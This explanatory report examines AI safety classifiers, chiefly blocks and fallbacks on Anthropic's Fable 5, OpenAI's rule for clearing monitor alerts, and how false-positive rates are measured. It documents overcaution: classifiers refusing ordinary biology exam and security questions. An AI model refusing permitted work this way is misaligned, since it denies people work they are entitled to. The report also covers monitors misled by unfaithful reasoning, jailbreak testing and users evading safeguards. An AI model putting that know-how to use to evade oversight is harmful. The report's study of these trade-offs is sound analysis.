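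Honest users don't know about the block either, so they can't edit the message, switch models or report a mistake. Anthropic therefore doesn't get the complaints that would reveal false positives, and outsiders can't check its belief that there were very few. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic would be about 3,000 in 10 million requests, but any AI researcher who got a weak answer could wonder whether their request was affected.

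Protests began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports objections from supporters of open AI research and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, said the policy would hinder people who develop AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

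The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. That may still be better for users than fewer errors they can't detect, because they can respond to a visible false block. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of block entirely.

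### Thirty minutes to clear a flag

OpenAI introduced a strict rule about silence for its own staff in August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now monitors training runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read.

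If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to determine "conclusively" that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is the opposite of the rule in Uber's test car, which kept going while the software checked whether the danger was real. OpenAI pauses a run if staff are unsure about an alert or don't respond to it. The rule will cause some needless pauses. As an invented example, suppose one top-priority alert in 100 is real and staff can clear 95% of the false ones in time. OpenAI would then pause about five harmless runs for every real violation. That seems reasonable if a violation could let a model with strong hacking skills reach other computers, but it would be hard to sustain if alerts came every hour.

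The rule also has weaknesses. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern, so the activity could continue for up to an hour before anyone pauses it, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. People also have to carry out the pause, and a research team with an expensive run in progress has a motive to dismiss an alert as false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. Investigators who rely on that reasoning could clear a correct alert.

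OpenAI similarly advises customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves, and to keep the action blocked if no reviewer is available. Pausing a training run mainly wastes time and money, but pausing an agent that has removed a company's old firewall rules and not yet added the new ones could leave the network open. The designer therefore also has to decide what state the agent must leave the system in before it stops.

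## How often AI classifiers block harmless requests

The third dispute is over measurement. Companies and outside testers have published figures from 0.05% to 99.4% for how often a safety classifier intervenes. All of these figures may be accurate, because they are measures of different things on different material. The table lists Anthropic's published figures.

| Date | System | Figure | What it counts | Sample | Source |
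|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First Constitutional Classifiers prototype | 44% | Refusals | Ordinary traffic | Sharma and colleagues |
| February 2025 | Its successor | 0.38 percentage points more | Increase in refusals | 5,000 conversations | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Probe and classifier | 0.05% | Requests the system would refuse | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cunningham and colleagues |
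| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards trigger | Early user data | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 20.9% | Trials with a fallback | Terminal-Bench, a coding test | Anthropic's system card |
| August 2026 | Fable 5, retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks | Anthropic's tests across its products | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per session | "Some users" | Axios |
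| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer (cyber 60%, biology 40%) | Blocks, compared with Fable 5.1 | Early tests in three products | Pogorelec |

OpenAI gave no number for GPT-5.3-Codex, but an outside team has since measured how often a later OpenAI model's classifiers stepped in.

### Nineteen conversations

The first two rows measure different things, so the drop from 44% to 0.38% to 0.05% across the first three rows is not a reliable measure of progress. The 44% is the share of traffic that the prototype refused, while the 0.38% is the increase in refusals after Anthropic added improved classifiers to a model that already refused some requests by itself. Anthropic measured the increase on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 conversations.

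A difference that small can easily be due to chance, and Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose the model alone refused 65 of 5,000 conversations and the guarded model refused 84 of another 5,000. The standard error of the difference is then about √(65 + 84), or 12 conversations, and the 95% interval runs from 5 fewer refusals to 43 more. The classifiers may have caused no extra refusals, or more than twice as many as the headline figure.

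Cunningham and colleagues later quoted the 0.38% as the older system's refusal rate and compared it with their own 0.05%, which suggests a drop of 87%. The drop is only about a third when the 0.05% is compared with the 0.073% they measured on live traffic for a pair of classifiers like the older system's. The second comparison is fairer because the same team measured both rates.

Measuring a rate of 0.05% also requires a far larger sample than 5,000 requests, which would contain only two or three refusals. A million requests would contain about 500 refusals, enough to estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value.

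### From requests to sessions, and from users to biologists

The 0.05% for the 2026 system and the "under 5%" for Fable 5 seem to differ by a factor of 100. But Cunningham and colleagues counted requests, and Anthropic counted sessions for Fable 5. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests at random, the share of sessions with at least one flag depends on how long the sessions are:

| Requests in a session | Sessions with at least one flag |
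|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |

The percentages alone can't show which classifier is stricter. If a typical session had 100 requests, the two figures could describe equally sensitive classifiers, though they probably don't, since Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects.

An average rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose all 5,000 false blocks in 10 million requests fall on biologists, who send 1% of the requests. Their false-block rate is then 5% (5,000 of 100,000), so a biologist who sends 200 requests a day gets ten false blocks a day on average. If false blocks were spread evenly across all requests, the same biologist would get one every ten days.

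This is close to what happened with Fable 5. Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, which could be true even if most biology and chemistry requests triggered them, provided few sessions involved those subjects. A programmer who sees a fallback in one session out of 50 and an immunologist who sees one in nearly every session could doubt each other's accounts, though both are consistent with the published average.

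### Reductions without a starting point

The later figures are percentage reductions, and Anthropic has not given the starting rate for each category. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would leave them in 0.45% of sessions if the starting rate was 3%, and in 0.15% if it was 1%.

Successive cuts multiply. If Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer cyber interventions than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 had 60% fewer than Fable 5.1, 16% of the original number would remain. For biology, an 85% cut followed by a 40% cut leaves 9%. Axios also reports an 85% cut for biology in its article on Fable 5.1, but this is probably the August cut repeated. Counting it twice would leave about 1%.

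Even these products are rough, because the cyber figure for Fable 5.1 is a rate per session for some users, while Pogorelec reports the change in blocks across the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork. The November figures hint that cyber classifiers caused most of the blocks. Cuts of 60% and 40% would produce the overall cut of 55% if cyber classifiers caused about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, leaving aside any other category.

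The block rate can also fall because the mix of users changes. If biologists stop using Fable, its block rate drops even though the classifier has not improved. Running the same set of requests through the old and new versions of the classifier would rule this out.

### More fallbacks than the company reported

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of coding agents, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 for at least one request in 27.6% of its trials. Anthropic had reported 20.9% for the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench. The study tested how agents cope with company security rules, so each of twelve models tried all 89 tasks three times under each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 801 trials per model. The researchers left Fable 5's fallback on and recorded which model answered each request.

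The difference doesn't show that Anthropic understated its figure. The 27.6% pools all three levels, two of which took away privileges the agent would normally have. An agent that keeps trying to get around a restriction may look more like an intruder. The classifier had probably changed too. Anthropic's figure dates from the June launch, and the software versions that Davidovich and colleagues list suggest they ran their trials in or after mid-July. By then Anthropic had installed the stricter cyber classifier that followed the Amazon report.

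The share of individual requests that went to Opus was even higher, at 29.9%. A trial counts as a fallback trial after a single switch, and more than half of these trials used both models, so they must have contained far more requests than the rest. Perhaps the classifier tends to flag the longest tasks, or Opus needs more steps to finish the tasks it receives. paddo describes a similar pattern in July, when users thought Fable 5 had come back from its suspension less capable. Within a day, an outside benchmark firm found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

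Davidovich and colleagues also counted 98 trials, across five of the twelve models, in which a company's safeguards blocked the request outright or cut off the answer.

| Model | Trials with an intervention (of 801) | Trials it ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI's rate is 5.4% if you count all flagged trials, or 2.2% if you count only those that failed. The rates differ because its programming tool reconnects after a flag and tries again, which recovered 25 of the 43 flagged trials. Fable 5 looks lenient here only because the table omits the 27.6% of its trials that involved a fallback.

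All 98 interventions occurred on 16 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. In one of these, the agent has to get a script past a web filter, and in another it has to break a cipher. These exercises harm nobody, but the filter task closely resembles what a cyber classifier is supposed to catch, so the fallback rate on this benchmark is not a false-positive rate. The same task could also get through on one attempt and be stopped on the next, so a tester who tries each request only once may get a different rate on another day.

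### Giraffes and rare diseases

Exam questions measure false positives more clearly, because hardly any of them could help an attacker. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions shortly before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August.

| Question set | Material | Questions | Refused |
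|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, with images | Specialist exams | 400 | 8.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases from symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Medical scans | 429 | 0% |

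Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set. Fable 5 refused 28% of all 6,845 questions. Without RareBench the figure would be 14.5%, so the average reflects the researchers' choice of tests more than how often Fable 5 refuses medical questions in general.

Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, supplied 92% of the refused questions but only 45% of the answered ones. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. A medical student studying basic science would therefore have met far more refusals than a doctor preparing for the clinical papers.

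The refusals on RareBench are harder to explain. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the original prompt's description of the model as a decision-support system for a specialist and reran the 1,115 refused cases, but Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It refused nearly every case from a collection made up largely of severe metabolic disorders in children, but only about half the cases from another collection. The paper attributes these two rates to the original prompt, although the case counts match the second run. Fable 5 also responded differently to cases with the same diagnosis, answering two of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same collection and refusing the third.

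The launch filter was meant to block almost all of biology, including basic science. Okonkwo and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the biology classifier, if it caused these refusals, was acting well outside its stated scope.

The paper also reports that the promised fallback to Opus never happened. Anthropic leaves API users to set up the fallback themselves, so the test shows how often the classifier fired. In Anthropic's own app, however, Opus would usually have answered the blocked requests.

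This choice can greatly change a benchmark score. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with fallback on. The score was 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. The difference comes from questions that Opus answered correctly after the classifier flagged them, so the classifier must have flagged at least about 38% of the set. Claude Code records the switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer, so a tester who doesn't search the logs would credit Fable with Opus's answers.

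*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a smaller test with no named author, used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects and found that 43 of the 120 questions (36%) were blocked.

| Subject | Blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

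One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, which the write-up stresses, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. None of the 15 computer security questions were blocked, which is consistent with a true block rate as high as 22%. The results do show that the biology filter blocked a lot of ordinary teaching material.

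The write-up also warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. Fable 5 ran with at least three levels of strictness between June and August, so a refusal rate is of little use without a date. Okonkwo and colleagues describe the filter before the August update. If the average cut of 85% had applied to the licensing exam, refusals there would have fallen from 17.4% to 2.6%, but the cut may have been larger or smaller on that exam.

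### Who decides what counts as harmless

Someone has to judge the flagged requests to turn a fallback rate into a false-positive rate. Very few people are trying to build a weapon, so most of the Fable 5 sessions with a fallback were probably harmless in the ordinary sense. Many of these blocks may still have been correct under Anthropic's narrower definition of a false positive. In the 120-question test, the rate falls from 36% to 30% if virology is excluded as a legitimate target for blocking.

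Outside reviewers could narrow the disagreement with a fairly small sample. If they read 400 flagged requests chosen at random and judged 380 harmless, they would estimate that 95% of all flagged requests are harmless, give or take about two points. They would have to publish the standard they used and, ideally, a separate result for each field of work.

Testers also have to decide what to do with requests that produce no verdict. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested five general-purpose models as screeners that sort harmless biological items from stand-ins for toxins. It left an item out of the calculation if the model declined or returned an error. Two of the models gave verdicts on 100 items of each kind. The results below assume that the other three were given as many.

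| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmless items without a verdict | Toxin stand-ins caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 100 | 0 | 1 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 63 | 37 | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 82 | 18 | 11 of 29 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 12 of 66 | 34 | 54 of 69 |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 0 of 100 | 0 | 2 of 100 |

Sonnet 5 has a false-positive rate of zero by this method, even though it returned nothing useful for 37 of the 100 harmless items. Haiku and Qwen have very low false-positive rates because they flagged almost nothing, even among the toxins. These models were stand-in screeners, not the classifiers that guard Fable, but the same choices about what to count affect any published rate.

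### Tests made of alarming words

Researchers have also built test sets to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger set of prompts that language models helped write.

The refusal rate on a test set like XSTest is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic, because the prompts were chosen as likely to trigger mistaken refusals. Suppose a model refuses 25 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or 10%. If only one real request in 1,000 resembles them, these mistakes affect 0.01% of traffic. Such sets are more useful for comparing models. The comparison should include the unsafe prompts, since a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

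XSTest is still in use. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) looked at 44 models and found that the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A ranking based on harm alone would put that model first without showing these extra refusals. The result doesn't prove that safer models always refuse more, because it concerns one model from one collection, and the researchers selected and scored that model on the same data.

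Newer tests rely less on alarming words and more on the work people do. Davidovich and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a 2026 test of AI agents, which showed that defences against prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads) can stop most attacks but still block much legitimate work. Exam questions have a similar advantage over trick questions, because nobody wrote them to provoke a classifier. A student who put 40 Step 1 questions to Fable 5 in July would have had about 12 refused.

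## What extra blocking prevents

The fourth dispute is whether a wider safety margin stops harm or only moves it elsewhere. That depends on how many dangerous requests arrive, how many more of them the wider margin catches, and how much harm a blocked user can still do with another tool.

Suppose 1,000 attackers each send one dangerous request, and a wider margin raises the number blocked from 950 to 990. If 36 of the 40 extra people blocked get equally good help from another model, the margin has stopped four attackers. The company's logs would show 40 extra blocks either way, because the other model usually belongs to someone else. More generally,

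harm prevented = *N* × *d* × (H_model − H_other)

where *N* is the number of dangerous requests, *d* is the extra share caught, H_model is the expected harm if the model answers, and H_other is the expected harm if the user has to turn to the best alternative. The product is zero if any one factor is zero, so a very effective block on help that anyone can download prevents nothing.

### How many dangerous requests arrive

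Companies can count only the misuse they detect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

Suspected misuse in biology is much rarer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

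Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

### What outside testers found

Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, according to The Hacker News (2026). Specialist teams that tested the model on long tasks also found none. These results are good evidence that the safeguards are strong, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. If one took 333 hours to find on average, 1,000 hours of searching would still miss it about 5% of the time, and ten people working full-time would put in 333 hours in less than a week.

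For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on its draft scale, so the report doesn't rule out a jailbreak one level down.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the British AI Security Institute (AISI), an experienced tester, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. Government testers had previously worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response to their findings.

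Anthropic said in June that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the stricter version that followed the Amazon report, but the public has only Anthropic's account of their assessment. If both versions were extraordinarily strong, the assessment gives no reason to think that the stricter one prevented more harm.

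The other tests also measure how well a complete set of safeguards resists attack. Measuring *d* would require running the same attacks against one classifier at a wide and a narrow setting. The nearest thing to direct evidence for the margin is Anthropic's judgement at the end of June that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor. Some had reached ambiguous material but none had reached the core harmful behaviour, which is how a margin should work. However, Anthropic was judging its own product after three days on the market, and anyone with a serious jailbreak had a reason not to report it.

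### Five suspected cases in biology

The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists who had evaded its regional restrictions. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers and institutions and said it did "not assert that they intended harm".

| Research | What the classifier did | What the user still got |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked all requests for help with the grant application | A platform that sent refused requests to a competitor's model |
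| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger Claude models | Limited help from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Allowed it | A complete grant application from Claude Opus 5 in about an hour |
| Cataloguing animal venoms and designing new molecules from them | Allowed most of it | Help with the catalogue and the design software |
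| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Allowed most of it | Help with the designs and progress reports |

The bird flu case is the best evidence that blocking can reduce dangerous help. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given.

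The chikungunya case is less encouraging. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the platform's operator was back within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers or reports about it.

Anthropic found both cases in May, before it released Fable 5, so the blocks came from its older and narrower classifiers. The cases support blocking help with making viruses more dangerous, but not the much wider margin that blocked a question about natural selection among giraffes.

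Fable's wider filter would probably have flagged the other three projects, because it covers virology, toxicology and molecular design. But since August, Fable has sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application. Blocking that user on Fable would therefore have denied them only what Fable could add to Opus 5's work. The application proposed deleting a gene to weaken the virus, so the help may have been harmless or even useful.

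Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't separate good from harmful uses of such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology skills is through programmes for trusted users. That conclusion fits Anthropic's commercial plans, and outsiders can't check the cases. But in three of the five cases, the text of the requests didn't settle whether the research was dangerous, which supports the conclusion.

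### Where blocked users go

The September report also describes a blocked user moving elsewhere. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to collect answers from Fable that would help it build a model with better hacking skills. Fable's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful, so Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

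Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu still released GLM 5.3. By October, it ranked first for cyber skills in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which covers models that anyone can download. Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much the collected answers contributed. The engineer behind the blog techtipsy used GLM 5.3 to fix a security flaw after Claude Code refused to help.

Attackers who stay with Anthropic still have capable models. Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks where its classifiers trigger, according to Anthropic's system card. The hacking groups in the September report used Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. One group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations, and part of its operation found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Opus has its own classifiers, which limit what attackers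 can get from the fallback, but these groups did serious damage without Fable.

The Amazon report is a case where *d* was high but the harm prevented was probably close to zero. Anthropic's stricter classifier stopped nearly every use of the reported technique, but a blocked attacker could have found the same software flaws with Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

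### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest alternative to control. Once people have copies, the developer can't monitor their requests, ban them or withdraw the model. H_other therefore depends heavily on how far these models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Raschka, compares general test scores, as does Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI also measures hacking skills, as do AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder.

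| Source | Skill | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long simulated attacks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months for GLM 5.3 |

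General scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, but an attacker needs a model that works on new problems.

Safeguards on the open models hardly slowed AISI's testers, and the models were also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

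*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to limit misuse by reducing the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Moonshot announced its results before the release, so outsiders couldn't yet check them.

A user who downloads the model can't simply switch this protection off, as they could with a classifier. But Moonshot also says it gave the new model substantially more training than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task. The new model may therefore be better at hacking despite the precautions, in which case an attacker would gain by switching to it.

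If open models keep catching up, a block on a closed model mainly delays attackers. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so with a lag of six to seven months, a downloadable model with the same hacking skills would arrive in December 2026 or January 2027. AISI warns that past lags may not predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking skill that closed models made in April.

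AISI describes such a delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. But if a safety margin also blocks the defenders, they lose some of that time.

### What false blocks cost

Suppose the wider margin in the earlier example stops four attackers, each of whom would have broken into one company. It also interrupts 10,000 defensive tasks. Nearly all the defenders finish the work another way, but 100 leave a flaw open, and attackers exploit four of those flaws. The margin then causes as many break-ins as it prevents. These figures are invented, but they show how a 1% failure rate among defenders could cancel the benefit.

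Delays in fixing flaws have also become more dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. An attacker with a downloadable model can therefore exploit a flaw in the days between the publication of a fix and its installation. If a defender's AI tool refuses to help, the system may stay exposed for longer.

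Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In July, it wrote that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and it quoted the US government's view that disclosing a new flaw is usually "clearly in the national interest". But it still blocks exploit writing, and techtipsy objects that defenders sometimes need to know whether a published exploit could work against their own service.

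Extra blocking delays biology research. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, but did not estimate how much work this delayed. Its later tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that the delays could be large. Nearly half of the proteins that the model designed to attach to 12 medical targets worked, compared with a typical success rate of 10% to 15%. With a 50% success rate, a laboratory would need to test an average of two designs to find one that works, rather than eight at 12.5%.

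A blocked biologist can still use Opus 5, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how well Opus 5 designs proteins. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a broader test of scientific work, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. If the gap in biology is similar, a scientist sent to Opus 5 could be unable to complete almost half of the tasks that Fable 5.1 would have completed. The block is meant to hinder people developing weapons, and it might hinder them just as much.

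The published evidence on both harms is thin. techtipsy's account is one anecdote, and in that case the flaw got fixed. To learn more, Anthropic could ask a random sample of users, a month after interrupting their defensive work, whether they had fixed the flaw. For biology, it could compare the progress of research teams that got early access to Mythos with that of similar teams still waiting.

### Why biology may be different

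A wide margin is hardest to justify for requests to find software flaws. There are many attackers, but they can use other models, and defenders need the same answers. Blocking exploit writing is easier to justify because programmers can often fix a flaw without an exploit, although the Firefox result shows that attackers have an alternative there too.

Biology has far fewer suspected cases, so extra blocking will usually stop nobody dangerous. But one successful attack could kill a great many people, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw within days. Even a small chance of preventing such an attack may therefore justify many false blocks.

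The alternatives may also be worse in biology. In August, Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities that they "could not find anywhere else". This is consistent with the bird flu researcher's experience with weaker models, which could organise data but not do expert-level biology.

That advantage may not last, though. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology as well as hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received. It is weaker than Fable, so it doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim, but people whom Fable blocks can use it instead. AISI's estimates cover only hacking, so they don't show how quickly that alternative will improve at biology.

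A few months' delay may also help less in biology than in software. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months if they know where to look. Developing a vaccine usually takes longer, and researchers may not know which virus to prepare for. But an attacker still needs a laboratory, materials and time after getting an answer from a model, so the company may have weeks to notice, as Anthropic did with the bird flu researcher.

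## Limits on false alarms that other fields have put in writing

People may agree on how often a classifier blocks harmless requests and on what the blocks prevent, but still disagree about who should set a limit on false alarms and on what basis. Engineers, regulators and a phone maker have already written down such limits, though most of the limits are on something other than the false-positive rate.

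| Where it applies | What counts | Limit | Who sets it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown systems in process plants | Spurious trips | Whatever the plant has stated | The plant | No set penalty |
| Control-room alarms | All alarms that reach one operator | About one every ten minutes | Industry committees | The plant's own corrective work |
| US nuclear reactors | All unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running | 3, 6 and 25 | The regulator | Closer oversight at each step |
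| Automatic braking in US cars | Extra braking in two staged tests | Less than 0.25 g | The regulator | The carmaker can't lawfully sell the model |
| Apple's abandoned image scanner | Wrongly flagged accounts | Under one in a trillion | Apple | Apple would have to demand more matches |

### A number the plant has to choose

IEC 61511 requires a plant's operator to state a maximum rate of spurious trips (false shutdowns) for each automatic safety function, but it doesn't set the figure. A single limit would make little sense, since a false shutdown may stop production for an hour at one plant and require a dangerous restart at another. The operator also bears most of the losses from both false shutdowns and missed hazards, so it has good reason to choose the limit carefully.

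A written limit can rule out a design. Suppose a plant allows at most one spurious trip every ten years. In the earlier example with common-cause failures, a single sensor just meets that limit, and two-out-of-three voting meets it easily, with about one trip in 100 years. One-out-of-two voting trips every five years, so the plant can't use it, even though it misses the fewest emergencies of the three.

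A plant can detect a large breach of the limit fairly quickly. If its true rate were one trip in ten years, two trips in the same year would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. A smaller breach is much harder to detect, because a plant that trips at twice that rate still has an 82% chance of going a year without a trip.

### One alarm every ten minutes

The best-known alarm limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009. According to ABB, the guide bases its limits on how much information an operator can process, because an overloaded operator may ignore the whole alarm system. It recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the guide's fourth edition.

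The figures are less scientific than their precision suggests. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, they rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees, which put the most an operator can manage at 12 new alarms an hour. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* lists 12 an hour as a typical target and 18 as the level at which a plant should act.

Many plants have missed the targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covered 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the limit of one alarm every ten minutes, and about a quarter had one to two in that time. The remaining 40% or so exceeded even the looser limit of two.

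These are limits on workload, so they count true and false alarms together. IChemE's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that needs the operator to act, so a signal that needs no action shouldn't be an alarm. But a plant could also meet the target by turning off alarms that matter.

An AI company could use the same method for the people who review flagged requests. At 12 flags an hour, a reviewer gets through 96 in an eight-hour shift, so the 5,010 flags in the example of 10 million requests would take about 52 shifts. Reviewers who do nothing else can probably work faster than control-room operators, who also have to run a plant. The company still has to hire enough reviewers or send them fewer flags. Such a limit protects the quality of the review, but it doesn't help a user whose request the classifier blocks automatically.

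### Unplanned reactor shutdowns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks how often each reactor has an unplanned shutdown, or scram. It divides the number of scrams in the past four quarters by the hours the reactor ran and multiplies by 7,000, which is about 80% of the hours in a year. The NRC's *Performance Indicators* page lists thresholds of 3, 6 and 25 for this rate. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission uses the same three thresholds in *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator* and counts both manual and automatic scrams.

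Under NRC guidance, crossing the first threshold may bring more oversight, crossing the second brings specific action by the regulator, and crossing the third means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. GlobalSpec describes a breach at the Callaway reactor in Missouri, which had three unplanned scrams in the last three quarters of 2020 and ran for fewer hours than usual that year. Three scrams in 7,000 hours would have been exactly at the limit, but three in 6,000 hours would have given a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours. The NRC moved Callaway to its second oversight category, which involves extra inspections and checks that the operator has corrected the problem.

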